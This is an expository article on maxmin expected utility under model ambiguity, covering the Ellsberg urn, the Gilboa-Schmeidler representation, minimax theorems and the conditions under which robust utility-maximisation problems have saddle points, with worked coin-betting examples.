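# Max-min expected utility under model ambiguity: when a robust utility-maximisation problem has a saddle point and when it does not

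## What problem does a maxmin agent solve, and what is a saddle point?

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing among actions when the agent does not know which probabilities govern their results. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions, each called a *model* (or *prior*), finds each action's lowest expected utility across the set, and takes the action for which this is highest. In economics the rule describes people who avoid bets with unknown odds. Statisticians knew a version of it by 1950 as Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. In mathematical finance it is called robust utility maximisation, where an investor picks a portfolio without trusting any single model of how prices move.

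The maxmin rule has the form of a game in which the agent chooses an action and an imagined opponent, called nature, responds with the model that gives that action the lowest expected utility. A saddle point is a pair of action and model that are best replies to each other. If the game has one, the agent's robust action is also optimal in an ordinary problem with a single known model, so the usual methods for such problems apply. If it has none, the agent has to consider the whole set of models at once.

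### Ambiguity and the urn

Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model is right. Risk is the easier case, in which the agent knows the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, but *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) made the distinction observable in people's choices.

Two urns each hold 100 balls, each red or black. The agent knows that one urn holds 50 of each colour but knows nothing about the proportions in the other. A ball is drawn from an urn, and a correct bet on its colour wins a prize. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) reports that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but many prefer to bet on the known urn, whatever the colour. No single probability of red in the unknown urn can explain those choices. Someone who prefers the known urn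 for a bet on red must put the chance of red in the unknown urn below one half, and the same preference for black puts the chance of black below one half, but the two chances must add up to one.

Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under one subjective probability. Ellsberg claimed that many careful people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms here, and he described their contrary choices as deliberate and orderly. His evidence came from hypothetical bets that he put to people he considered reasonable. That evidence suits his claim but leaves open how common the pattern is.

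Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for drawing red from the unknown urn, because nothing the agent knows favours red over black. Gilboa and Marinacci see the appeal of this argument but think the symmetry of the urns is misleading, and their opening example has none. In it, John is a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, and five online calculators estimate his ten-year risk of heart disease at 25, 25, 27, 50 and 53 per cent. It is hard to say which estimate he should adopt, or what weights he should use to average them.

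### The Gilboa-Schmeidler representation

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, asked what pattern of choices amounts to the maxmin rule. An *act* in their setting assigns to each state of the world a lottery over outcomes. With one ball to draw, the states are red and black, and a bet on red is the act that gives the prize in the red state and nothing in the black one. They proved that a ranking of acts satisfies their axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a set of models $C$ such that the agent ranks every act $f$ by

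$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP .$$

The integral is the expected utility of $f$ under the model $P$. The set $C$ is non-empty, closed (it contains the limits of its members) and convex (it contains every probability mixture of its members). The agent's choices determine $u$ up to its zero and unit, and they determine $C$ uniquely unless the agent is indifferent among all acts.

Most of the axioms are routine. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state is ranked at least as high. The theory departs from the standard one in how it treats the *independence* axiom. In the standard theory, an agent who prefers $f$ to $g$ must also prefer a mixture of $f$ with any third act $h$ to a mixture of $g$ with $h$ in the same proportion. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, an even chance of what either act would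 give there.

Hedging is the trouble with independence. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black in the unknown urn. Mix them half and half, and the result is an even chance of the prize whichever ball comes out, so the ambiguity has gone. Yet independence, with the bet on black in the role of $h$, forces the agent to be indifferent between this mixture and the plain bet on black. Gilboa and Schmeidler put two weaker axioms in its place:

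- *Uncertainty aversion*: if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
- *Certainty-independence*: a preference for $f$ over $g$ survives mixing with $h$ whenever $h$ is constant, that is, whenever it gives the same lottery in every state.

A constant act has the same payoff in every state, so it cannot serve as a hedge. Gilboa and Marinacci compare mixing another act with it to changing the unit of measurement.

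The formula satisfies both axioms. Under any one model, the expected utility of a half-and-half mixture is the average of the expected utilities of $f$ and $g$, and the minimum of an average is never below the average of the minimums. The mixture does strictly better when $f$ and $g$ have no worst model in common, as with the bets on red and on black. Mixing with a constant act worth $k$ turns every expected utility $x$ into $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12k$, so the order of the acts doesn't change. The harder part of the theorem is the converse, that every ranking with these properties comes from some set $C$. If the agent satisfies independence for all $h$, then $C$ contains a single model and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

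Outcomes in this set-up are lotteries with known odds, which is a little strange in a theory about not knowing the odds. *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors* (Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, 2000) derives the same formula, with a unique convex $C$, for acts that pay amounts from an interval of numbers instead of lotteries. So the representation does not depend on the lotteries, although they make the axioms simpler to state.

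### The game against nature

Nothing in the axioms mentions an opponent, but the minimum in the formula reads naturally as somebody's move. Battigalli, in *Notes on Expected Utility and Uncertainty Aversion*, describes the agent as behaving as if an adversarial nature chose the composition of the urn after seeing the agent's action. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to the agent and $U(a,P)$ the expected utility of action $a$ under model $P$. Two numbers then matter:

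$$\underline V=\max_{a\in A}\min_{P\in C}U(a,P),\qquad \overline V=\min_{P\in C}\max_{a\in A}U(a,P).$$

The *lower value* $\underline V$ is the highest expected utility the agent can guarantee when nature moves last. The *upper value* $\overline V$ is the lowest expected utility nature can limit the agent to when the agent moves last, knowing the model. If a maximum or minimum is not attained, the formulas use the least upper bound or greatest lower bound instead. The difference $\overline V-\underline V$ is the *duality gap*.

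Believing literally in this opponent would seem paranoid, since there is no reason for the odds in an urn to depend on how someone bets. Gilboa and Marinacci raise this objection and answer that the theorem describes behaviour. A person whose choices satisfy the axioms acts *as if* minimising expected utility over $C$, and $C$ may reflect temperament as much as information. An agent who knows only that the true model lies in some large set may behave like a maxmin agent with a much smaller one. The objection is stronger when $C$ contains every model that the evidence allows, because the rule then considers only the worst of them, and an agent might reasonably want a less cautious rule.

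Moving last can never hurt, so the lower value should not exceed the upper. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, gives the short argument. For any action $a_0$ and any model $P_0$,

$$\min_{P}U(a_0,P)\;\le\;U(a_0,P_0)\;\le\;\max_{a}U(a,P_0).$$

The left end does not depend on $P_0$ and the right end does not depend on $a_0$, so we can take the supremum of the left end over $a_0$ and the infimum of the right end over $P_0$ to get $\underline V\le\overline V$.

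A *saddle point* is a pair $(a^*,P^*)$ such that

$$U(a,P^*)\;\le\;U(a^*,P^*)\;\le\;U(a^*,P)\qquad\text{for all } a\in A,\ P\in C.$$

At a saddle point $(a^*, P^*)$, the action $a^*$ maximises the agent's expected utility under $P^*$, and $P^*$ minimises the expected utility of $a^*$ among the models in the ambiguity set. The model $P^*$ is called the *worst-case model*, or least favourable prior.

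A saddle point exists exactly when the two values agree and both sides attain them, meaning that some action guarantees $\underline V$ and some model holds the agent to $\overline V$. Suppose first that $(a^*,P^*)$ is a saddle point. Then $\overline V\le\max_aU(a,P^*)=U(a^*,P^*)=\min_PU(a^*,P)\le\underline V$. Since $\underline V\le\overline V$ always holds, the values are equal, $a^*$ attains the lower one and $P^*$ the upper one. Now suppose instead that the values share a common number $V$, that $a^*$ attains the lower value and that $P^*$ attains the upper. Then

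$$V=\min_PU(a^*,P)\;\le\;U(a^*,P^*)\;\le\;\max_aU(a,P^*)=V,$$

so all of these are equal, which is the definition of a saddle point written another way.

A saddle point requires the max-min and min-max values to be attained as well as equal. Suppose an agent bets on red or black, a win gives utility 1 and a loss 0, and the share of red balls can be anything strictly above 0.6 and at most 0.9. Both values are 0.6, but there is no saddle point because no model in the set minimises the expected utility of a bet on red. If the set also included the model with a share of exactly 0.6, that model and the bet on red would form a saddle point.

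When a saddle point exists, every maxmin action is a best reply to the worst-case model $P^*$, but a best reply to $P^*$ need not be a maxmin action. Solving the ordinary problem under $P^*$ therefore may not solve the robust problem. If the share of red lies anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the worst-case share is 0.5, and at that share bets on red and black are equally good. But the bet on red guarantees at least a 0.5 chance of winning, while the bet on black could have a chance as low as 0.1.

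### The urn bet

In the wholly unknown urn, the share of red, $p$, can be anything in $[0,1]$. The agent must bet on one colour, red or black. The expected utility is $p$ for red and $1-p$ for black.

If the agent moves first, nature responds to a bet on red by choosing $p=0$ and to a bet on black by choosing $p=1$. Either way the expected utility is 0, so $\underline V=0$. If nature moves first, the agent sees $p$ and bets on the likelier colour, for an expected utility of $\max(p,1-p)$. Nature minimises this by choosing $p=\tfrac12$, so $\overline V=\tfrac12$. The duality gap is $\tfrac12$, so there is no saddle point.

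The best replies also form a cycle. Nature's best reply to red is $p=0$, the agent's best reply to $p=0$ is black, nature's best reply to black is $p=1$, and the agent's best reply to $p=1$ is red. The cycle does not stop at $p=\tfrac12$. The agent is indifferent between the colours there, but whichever one the agent picks, nature does better by moving $p$ away from one half.

Calder's example of a game whose two values differ is the same bet, rescaled. The agent picks $x=1$ or $x=-1$, nature picks $y$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the payoff is $xy$. Setting $y=2p-1$ turns one game into the other, and the values become $-1$ and $0$. Calder points out that the agent's choice set $\{-1,1\}$ is not convex. Minimax theorems, which guarantee that the two values are equal, usually assume convexity on both sides. Tossing a coin to pick the colour would give the agent an option between the two bets.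 Ellsberg remarked in a footnote that this option might change people's choices, but his questions did not offer it.

How large the gap is depends on the set of models as well as on the actions:

| Possible shares of red | Lower value | Upper value | Saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| anything from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | none |
| only 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | none |
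| anything from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | bet on red, share 0.6 |

If red is at least as likely as black under every model in a closed set, a saddle point exists even though the exact share is ambiguous. A saddle point may not exist when the better bet depends on the model.

### Why the axioms give a convex set

Two rows of the table have the same end points and the same lower value, and differ only in whether the set includes the shares between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin agent would make the same choice in both cases because the expected utility of any fixed act is linear in the model. An act worth $x$ on red and $y$ on black has expected utility $px+(1-p)y$, and the minimum of this over an interval always occurs at an end. *Convexification*, which adds all probability mixtures of the models already in the set, therefore never changes the minimum for any act.

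Choices reveal only these minimums, so we cannot use them to distinguish the two-model set from the filled-in one. To single out one set $C$, Gilboa and Schmeidler use the convention that it is convex. For each pattern of utilities across states, their proof constructs a model that attains the minimum, and $C$ is the closure of the convex hull of all these models. It is the largest set consistent with the agent's choices, and the only one that is closed and convex.

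People who apply the rule usually begin instead with hypotheses or an existing economic model. The hypotheses might be John's five calculators or, in Battigalli's lecture example, an urn of ten balls of which four, five or six are red. Battigalli interprets the set in the axioms as the convex hull of such a list. Those who begin with a model let one or more of its parameters range over an interval, a freedom that Gilboa and Marinacci count among the attractions of the maxmin approach.

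An interval of parameters need not give a convex set of models. If two balls are drawn with replacement from the unknown urn and the share of red is $p$, the chances of two reds, one of each colour and two blacks are $p^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$. An even mixture of the all-red urn and the all-black urn gives one half, zero and one half, which no single value of $p$ produces. The mixture describes someone who is sure that the urn has only one colour and thinks red and black equally likely.

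The distinction does not affect the agent's guarantee, since the lower value is the same with or without the mixtures. But it can determine whether a saddle point exists, because the mixtures give nature more models to choose from when nature moves first. In the table, adding the shares between 0.4 and 0.6 lowers the upper value from 0.6 to 0.5 and halves the duality gap.

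## Which conditions guarantee a saddle point in a single decision?

The urn bet has a duality gap because the agent must choose red or black, with no option in between. The main minimax theorems rule out such a gap under conditions on the set of actions, the set of models and the payoff. These conditions often all hold when an investor chooses how much to stake.

### The theorems of von Neumann, Sion and Fan

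John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. The agent has finitely many actions, nature has finitely many states, and each side may mix its options in any proportions. Let $M$ be the matrix of utilities, with a row for each action and a column for each state. Let $x$ list the probabilities with which the agent takes each action, and $y$ the probabilities of the states. The expected utility is $x^{T}My$, and

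$$\max_x\min_y\,x^{T}My=\min_y\max_x\,x^{T}My .$$

Both sides attain their values, so the game has a saddle point. Here $y$ is a model. The theorem covers an agent who allows for every distribution over the states and may randomise.

Most decisions under ambiguity look different. The agent chooses an amount of money, and the set of models contains only some of the possible distributions. Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, a survey from 1995, traces how mathematicians widened the theorem to cover such cases. Von Neumann himself replaced the lists of options by compact convex sets in 1937. (In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded.) The version that people now cite most often came two decades later, when Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved the following. Let the set of actions $A$ and the set of models $C$ be convex, and let at least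 one of them be compact. Suppose that

- for each model $P$, the payoff $U(a,P)$ is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in the action $a$;
- for each action $a$, the payoff is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in the model $P$.

Then

$$\sup_{a\in A}\inf_{P\in C}U(a,P)=\inf_{P\in C}\sup_{a\in A}U(a,P).$$

*Quasi-concave* means that, for every number $c$, the actions with a payoff of at least $c$ form a convex set. Every concave function has this property. *Upper semicontinuous* means that if a sequence of actions approaches $a$, the payoff of $a$ is at least as high as the limit of their payoffs, so the payoff may jump up at a limit but never down. The conditions on the model are reversed. The payoff must be quasi-convex in the model, meaning that the models with a payoff of at most $c$ form a convex set for every $c$, and lower semicontinuous, meaning that it may jump down at a limit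 but never up.

Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a note of December 1952, had already removed the geometry from the hypotheses. In his version the actions need not lie in a space where one can draw lines between them. It is enough that for any two actions $a_1$, $a_2$ and any weight $t$ between 0 and 1 there is an action $a_0$ with

$$U(a_0,P)\ \ge\ t\,U(a_1,P)+(1-t)\,U(a_2,P)\quad\text{for every model }P,$$

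and that the models satisfy the same condition with the inequality reversed. If the set of models is compact and the payoff is lower semicontinuous in the model, the two values agree. The theorem has no continuity condition on the actions at all.

Sion's theorem allows payoffs that are only quasi-concave and quasi-convex, while Fan's does not require continuity in one of the two variables, so neither is more general than the other. Fan's is often more convenient for expected utility.

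### What each hypothesis does

Convexity of the action set gives the agent something between two extremes. Fan also proved a test that shows exactly how its absence hurts. When both sets are compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in the right directions, the values agree if and only if, for every finite list of actions and every finite list of models, some action $a_0$ and some model $P_0$ satisfy

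$$U(a_i,P_0)\le U(a_0,P_k)\quad\text{for every listed action } a_i \text{ and listed model } P_k .$$

In the urn bet, the actions are the two colours and the models are the all-red and all-black urns. Whichever colour is $a_0$, a bet on it wins nothing in one of the two urns, so the right-hand side is 0 for some $k$. But for any share of red, one of the two bets wins with probability at least one half. No pair therefore passes the test, which confirms the gap.

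A convex set of actions does not guarantee a saddle point if the payoff is not concave in the action. Suppose someone with wealth 1 may stake any amount $h$ between $-1$ and 1 on heads at even odds, where a negative $h$ is a bet on tails. This person likes risk and has utility $w^2$ for wealth $w$. If the chance of heads is $p$, the expected utility is $1+h^2+2h(2p-1)$. Let $p$ lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The best guarantee comes from staking everything on one side and is worth 1.6. If nature moves first, its best choice is $p=0.5$, and either extreme stake is then worth 2. The gap of 0.4 means there is no saddle point. A risk-averse agent would value the stakes in between, but this one effectively chooses between staking everything on heads and staking everything on tails.

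Expected utility is linear in the model, so the payoff is convex in nature's choice. The set of models may not be convex, however, and a nonconvex set can leave a gap between the max-min and min-max values.

Semicontinuity rules out certain jumps in the payoff, and Sion gave an example in which only this condition fails. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The payoff to the maximiser is 0 if the maximiser's number is below one half and the minimiser picks 0, or if the maximiser's number is at least one half and the minimiser picks 1. Otherwise it is 1. A minimiser who moves last can always force 0, and a maximiser who moves last can always get 1, so the max-min value is 0 and the min-max value is 1. Semicontinuity fails only when the minimiser picks 1, because the payoff then falls from 1 to 0 as the maximiser's number reaches one half. This example cannot arise with expected utility,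 which is linear in the minimiser's choice. In Sion's example, for a fixed action of the maximiser, the payoff is 1 except at one end of the minimiser's interval, where it is 0, so it is not linear.

Without compactness, the lower and upper values can differ because players can make ever more extreme choices. Suppose each side names a whole number, possibly at random, and the agent wins if the agent's number is larger. The sets of random choices are convex, and the chance of winning is linear in each side's choice. But whatever distribution the agent uses, nature can name a number so large that the agent almost never exceeds it, and the agent can do the same to nature, so the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1. If either side had a largest permitted number, the values would agree.

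If either the set of actions or the set of models is compact, the max-min and min-max values are equal, but only the compact set is guaranteed to contain an optimal choice. If the set of models is compact, a worst-case model exists, but the existence of a best action needs a separate argument. For example, suppose a risk-neutral agent may stake any sum on heads, and the chance of heads is at least 0.55. The value is infinite whether the stake or the model is chosen first, and no stake is best.

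### A proof that needs only calculus

Calder proves the theorem in a case that covers many examples: both sets are convex, compact subsets of finite-dimensional space with non-empty interiors, and the payoff is continuous, concave in the action and convex in the model. The argument follows one that Hukukane Nikaidô published in 1959. It starts from the fact that $(a,P)$ is a saddle point exactly when $U(b,P)\le U(a,Q)$ for every action $b$ and every model $Q$. The function

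$$\Phi(a,P)=\int_C\int_A\big(U(b,P)-U(a,Q)\big)_+^2\,db\,dQ,$$

where $x_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, adds up all violations of that condition. It is never negative, and it is 0 only at a saddle point.

Since $\Phi$ is continuous and the sets are compact, it has a minimum at some pair $(a^*,P^*)$. The task is to show that the minimum is 0. Write $g(b,Q)=U(b,P^*)-U(a^*,Q)$ for the violations at this pair. Now pick any other pair $(a,P)$ and move a small fraction $t$ of the way towards it. Convexity of the sets keeps the new pair inside them. Concavity in the action and convexity in the model ensure that each difference at the new pair is at most

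$$(1-t)\,g(b,Q)+t\,\big[U(b,P)-U(a,Q)\big].$$

$\Phi$ cannot fall below its minimum, so the derivative of the resulting bound at $t=0$ cannot be negative. This gives

$$\Phi(a^*,P^*)\ \le\ \int_C\int_A g(b,Q)_+\,\big[U(b,P)-U(a,Q)\big]\,db\,dQ .$$

We multiply both sides by $g(a,P)_+$ and integrate over all pairs $(a,P)$. Exchanging $(a,P)$ and $(b,Q)$ on the right-hand side now changes only the sign of the bracket, so the right-hand side equals its own negative and must be 0. The left-hand side is $\Phi(a^*,P^*)$ times the integral of $g_+$, so either $\Phi(a^*,P^*)$ is 0 or $g_+$ is 0 everywhere. In the second case $\Phi(a^*,P^*)$ is also 0, because it is the integral of $g_+^2$.

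This argument uses every hypothesis. Sion's proof does not assume continuity, and it uses compactness differently. If the upper value were above some number $c$, the agent would have, for every model, some action worth more than $c$. When the set of models is compact, finitely many of these actions are enough to provide one worth more than $c$ under each model. Sion observed that this reduction from an infinite game to a finite one is the crucial step in all the minimax theorems.

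### Staking money on a coin

Robust utility maximisation fits these theorems well. Expected utility is linear in the model. For a risk-averse investor it is also concave in the stake, because final wealth is linear in the stake, utility is concave in wealth, and averaging over outcomes preserves concavity. With finitely many outcomes, any closed set of models is compact, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the outcomes form a compact space, such as a closed interval, the set of all models on it is compact in the usual topology for probability distributions. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) uses this fact and Sion's theorem to prove a minimax result for continuous variables. Markets with unbounded prices or infinitely many scenarios need more care.

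Take an agent with wealth 1 and logarithmic utility who stakes $h$ on heads at even odds. Wealth becomes $1+h$ after heads and $1-h$ after tails, so

$$U(h,p)=p\ln(1+h)+(1-p)\ln(1-h).$$

If the agent knows $p$, setting the derivative to zero gives the best stake, $h=2p-1$. If the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, the worst model for any bet on heads is $p=0.55$, because expected utility rises with $p$ at the rate $\ln\frac{1+h}{1-h}$, which is positive when $h>0$. The best stake against that model is 0.1, which gives an expected utility of $0.55\ln1.1+0.45\ln0.9\approx0.0050$.

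The table gives the expected utility of four stakes under three of the models.

| Stake on heads | $p=0.55$ | $p=0.60$ | $p=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | **0.0050** | 0.0150 | 0.0251 |
| 0.2 | −0.0001 | 0.0201 | 0.0404 |
| 0.3 | −0.0162 | 0.0147 | 0.0457 |

The entry in bold is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row, as the two saddle-point inequalities require. The inequalities also hold for stakes and models outside the table. The left-hand inequality holds because $U(h,0.55)$ is strictly concave in $h$ and has zero slope at $h=0.1$, so every other stake does worse under $p=0.55$. The right-hand one holds because $U(0.1,p)=0.0050+0.2007\,(p-0.55)$ to four decimals, so every other model in the interval gives the agent higher expected utility. A stake of 0.2 is the best reply to $p=0.6$, the middle of the interval, but the two do not form a saddle point,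 because expected utility at that stake is lower under $p=0.55$, where it is slightly negative.

If the interval for $p$ widens to run from 0.4 to 0.6, the saddle point is $h=0$, $p=0.5$, with value 0. Under $p=0.5$ the expected utility of a stake $h$ is $\tfrac12\ln(1-h^2)$, which is negative unless $h=0$, and a stake of 0 yields 0 under every model. The agent who had to name a colour faced a duality gap of 0.1 with the same interval. This agent faces no gap because it can choose any stake, including none.

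### When the set contains a fair model

An agent with one model bets at even odds unless the probability of heads, $p$, is exactly 0.5. A small stake on heads raises expected utility if $p$ is above 0.5, and a small stake on tails raises it if $p$ is below. A maxmin agent stays out for a range of beliefs. If $p$ can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst model is $p=0.4$ for a bet on heads and $p=0.6$ for a bet on tails. Under these models a small stake on either side loses on average, and a stake of 0.1 guarantees an expected utility of only −0.0251.

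The same reasoning works at any odds. Suppose the agent can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. When $p$ can be anywhere between 0.55 and 0.65, the agent buys at prices below 0.55, sells at prices above 0.65, and does not trade at prices in between. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang described such an interval of no-trade prices in 1992.

*Who Would Invest Only in the Risk-Free Asset?* (Azevedo, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to markets in which prices move continuously. Under its assumptions, which include a convex and compact set of models, a maxmin investor holds only the riskless asset if and only if the set contains a fair model, meaning one under which no permitted strategy makes a gain on average. If the set contains a fair model, a risk-averse investor cannot gain from any risky position under that model, so no risky position has a better guarantee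 than staying out. The converse uses the saddle point. If staying out is the robust choice, the set must contain a worst-case model under which staying out is also the ordinary best choice, and a risk-averse investor with smooth utility and a single model stays out only if that model is fair. The argument fails for a set containing only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which is not convex. The agent still stays out, but staying out is not the best choice under either model alone.

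How much doubt does it take to stop an investor from trading? Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, gives an exact answer for one common way of building the set. The investor has a reference model $P_0$ and takes seriously every model $P$ whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from it,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_{\omega}P(\omega)\ln\frac{P(\omega)}{P_0(\omega)},$$

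is at most some radius $c$. The sum runs over the possible outcomes $\omega$, and the divergence is larger the more easily data from $P$ would expose $P_0$ as wrong. A *pricing measure* is a model under which every asset costs exactly what it pays on average. For the coin at even odds, that model is $p=0.5$. Let $\bar c$ be the smallest divergence of any pricing measure from $P_0$. In a market with one period and finitely many outcomes, and with no way to make a riskless profit, Aboussalah proves that the investor holds no risky asset exactly when $c\ge\bar c$. The threshold is the same for every strictly increasing, strictly concave and smooth utility function. The reason is that a very small stake changes utility almost in proportion to the gain, so only the sign of the worst expected gain matters.

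The proof uses few properties of the divergence. For any compact convex set of models, taking no risky position maximises worst-case expected utility if and only if the set contains a pricing measure, which may give some outcomes zero probability.

For the coin, let the reference model be $p=0.6$. The threshold is the divergence of $p=0.5$ from it, which is 0.0204. A radius of 0.0051, a quarter of the threshold, admits models from 0.55 to just under 0.65, nearly the interval in the table. A log investor who trusted $p=0.6$ would stake 0.2. With this radius, the stake would halve to 0.1.

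Aboussalah also proves that below the threshold, doubt has exactly the same effect on a log investor as greater risk aversion. Relative risk aversion is usually measured by $\gamma$ in the utility function $w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, with logarithmic utility as the case $\gamma=1$. For the coin, the doubter who stakes 0.1 behaves like someone who trusts $p=0.6$ completely and has $\gamma\approx2.02$. If the odds or the available assets change, the same radius of doubt corresponds to a different $\gamma$.

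The theorem does not fix the radius. Aboussalah ties it to the length of the data, using the Black-Scholes model, in which the stock price has a constant average growth rate and a constant volatility. Suppose a log investor guards against every average return in the 95 per cent confidence interval for U.S. stocks. With the record from 1926 to 2026, the investor still holds stock, and acts like an investor with $\gamma=1.76$ who fully trusts the estimated return. If the same ratio of average return to risk came from 18.66 years of data or fewer, the investor would hold no stock. So maxmin caution can explain why some people own no shares if they rely on a short record or doubt the long one more than its statistical error warrants.

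### An agent who looks like a Bayesian

The robust action at a saddle point is a best reply to the worst-case model, so someone who watched the first coin bettor stake 0.1 could not tell whether the bettor was being cautious or was a Bayesian certain that $p=0.55$. When a saddle point exists, one can also look for the robust action by computing the best expected utility achievable under each model if it were known, finding the model for which this is lowest, and solving the ordinary problem under that model.

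Wald's statistical theory has the same structure. A statistician chooses a procedure, nature chooses an unknown parameter, and a prior over the parameter is a mixture of nature's choices. When a minimax theorem holds, the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss is a Bayes procedure, optimal for the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes the minimum expected loss as large as possible. Wald needed the theorem for larger sets than von Neumann's, and Simons notes that Wald's work on statistical decisions led him to extend it in 1945.

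Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe the least favourable model in another way. They define the entropy of a model, for a given decision problem, as the expected loss that remains when the agent knows the model and responds as well as possible. The worst-case model is the one with the highest entropy in the set. For a forecaster who announces probabilities and receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, this is Claude Shannon's entropy from information theory. The coin bet is that problem in disguise. Staking $h$ is like announcing $q=(1+h)/2$ as the chance of heads, since final wealth is then $2q$ after heads and $2(1-q)$ after tails. If the agent knows $p$, the best attainable expected utility is

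$$\ln2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is $\ln 2$ minus the Shannon entropy of the coin. Nature therefore picks the most unpredictable coin that the set allows: 0.55 in the first interval and 0.5 in the second.

A single choice by a max-min agent may look Bayesian even when a series of choices by the same agent does not. A Bayesian keeps the same belief whatever bets are on offer, while the worst-case model changes with the bet. The agent whose interval runs from 0.55 to 0.65 buys the heads ticket at 0.50 as if $p$ were 0.55, and sells it at 0.70 as if $p$ were 0.65. At 0.60 the agent does not trade, though anyone who believed $p$ was 0.55 would sell.

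The method can also fail at its last step when the worst-case model has several best replies, as it did for the urn whose share of red could be as low as one half. The same happens when a risk-neutral bettor faces a coin with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Every stake is a best reply to $p=0.5$, but only a stake of 0 is robust.

If the best reply is unique, the difficulty disappears, because the robust action is a best reply and so must be that one. The log investor's best reply is unique because the utility is strictly concave. Grünwald and Dawid give a weaker sufficient condition, that all best replies to a model have the same expected loss as one another under every other model in the set. Guessing which outcome will occur, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess, violates this condition. The best guesses are the most likely outcomes, and when two outcomes tie, the two guesses have different expected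 losses under other models. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction for rules that predict one variable from another. The weak version of its theorem guarantees only that some best rule for the worst-case distribution is robust. The strong version also assumes that the best rule varies continuously with the distribution, and it guarantees that every best rule for the worst case is robust.

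## What breaks the saddle point in a single decision?

In the coin bet, an investor with wealth 1 and logarithmic utility stakes $h$ on heads at even odds. When the chance of heads $p$ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the stake $h=0$ and the model $p=0.5$ formed a saddle point. Now suppose the coin comes from one of two machines, so that $p$ is either 0.4 or 0.6.

### A hole in the set of models

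Under the two-machine set, any stake on heads loses on average if $p=0.4$, and any stake on tails loses on average if $p=0.6$. The best guarantee is therefore still 0, at $h=0$. If nature moves first, however, it has to pick one of the two coins. An agent who sees $p=0.6$ stakes 0.2 on heads, an agent who sees $p=0.4$ stakes 0.2 on tails, and both expect

$$\ln 2+0.6\ln0.6+0.4\ln0.4\approx0.0201 .$$

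The lower value is 0 and the upper value is 0.0201, so there is no saddle point.

Filling the hole removes the gap, and it does so without changing anything the agent cares about. Let $P=\sum_i\lambda_iP_i$ be a probability mixture of models in a set $C$. Expected utility is linear in the model, so for any action $a$

$$U(a,P)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,U(a,P_i)\ \ge\ \min_i U(a,P_i)\ \ge\ \inf_{Q\in C}U(a,Q).$$

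No mixture of members of $C$ is worse for $a$ than the worst case in $C$. Convexifying $C$ therefore leaves every action's worst case unchanged, so it preserves the ranking of the actions, the robust choice and the lower value.

For an agent who knows that $P$ is right, the best expected utility is $V(P)=\sup_aU(a,P)$. Enlarging the set of models can lower the upper value but cannot raise it, because the upper value is the infimum of $V$ over that set. $V$ is also convex, since it is a supremum of functions linear in $P$, so its value at a mixture is at most the average of its values at the models mixed. In the coin bet, $V$ is 0.0201 at both 0.4 and 0.6 but 0 at 0.5.

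The proof depends on linearity in the probabilities. Suppose an agent ranks bets by mean minus variance, and a bet pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails. The bet scores 2 if the coin has two heads and 0 if it has two tails. Under the mixture that gives heads probability $p=0.25$, the mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.75, so convexification lowers the worst-case score from 0 to −0.25.

De Vries and Toda (2026), in *Robust Asset-Liability Management*, apply the linear argument to a fund manager who picks bonds to cover future payments and fears the worst change in interest rates. In the corresponding set of models, each model assigns probability one to a single change. The set is not convex, because an even mixture of two of these models assigns probability one half to each of two changes. De Vries and Toda show that expanding the set to include every probability distribution over the possible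 changes leaves the manager's problem the same.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) extends the result to agents who suspect that none of their models is exactly right. Such an agent also considers models outside the set, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. For each model $q$ in the set, the agent in effect takes the expected value of a transformed utility under $q$ and then undoes the transformation. The expected value is still linear in $q$ and the transformation preserves order, so an agent with a list of models and an agent with the list's closed convex hull rank all acts the same way.

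In the coin bet, a saddle point always exists when the possible values of $p$ form a closed interval, but it can also exist when the set has a gap. If $p$ is either 0.55 or 0.65, the stake 0.1 and the model $p=0.55$ form a saddle point, as they did for the interval from 0.55 to 0.65, because no model between those values minimises expected utility at that stake.

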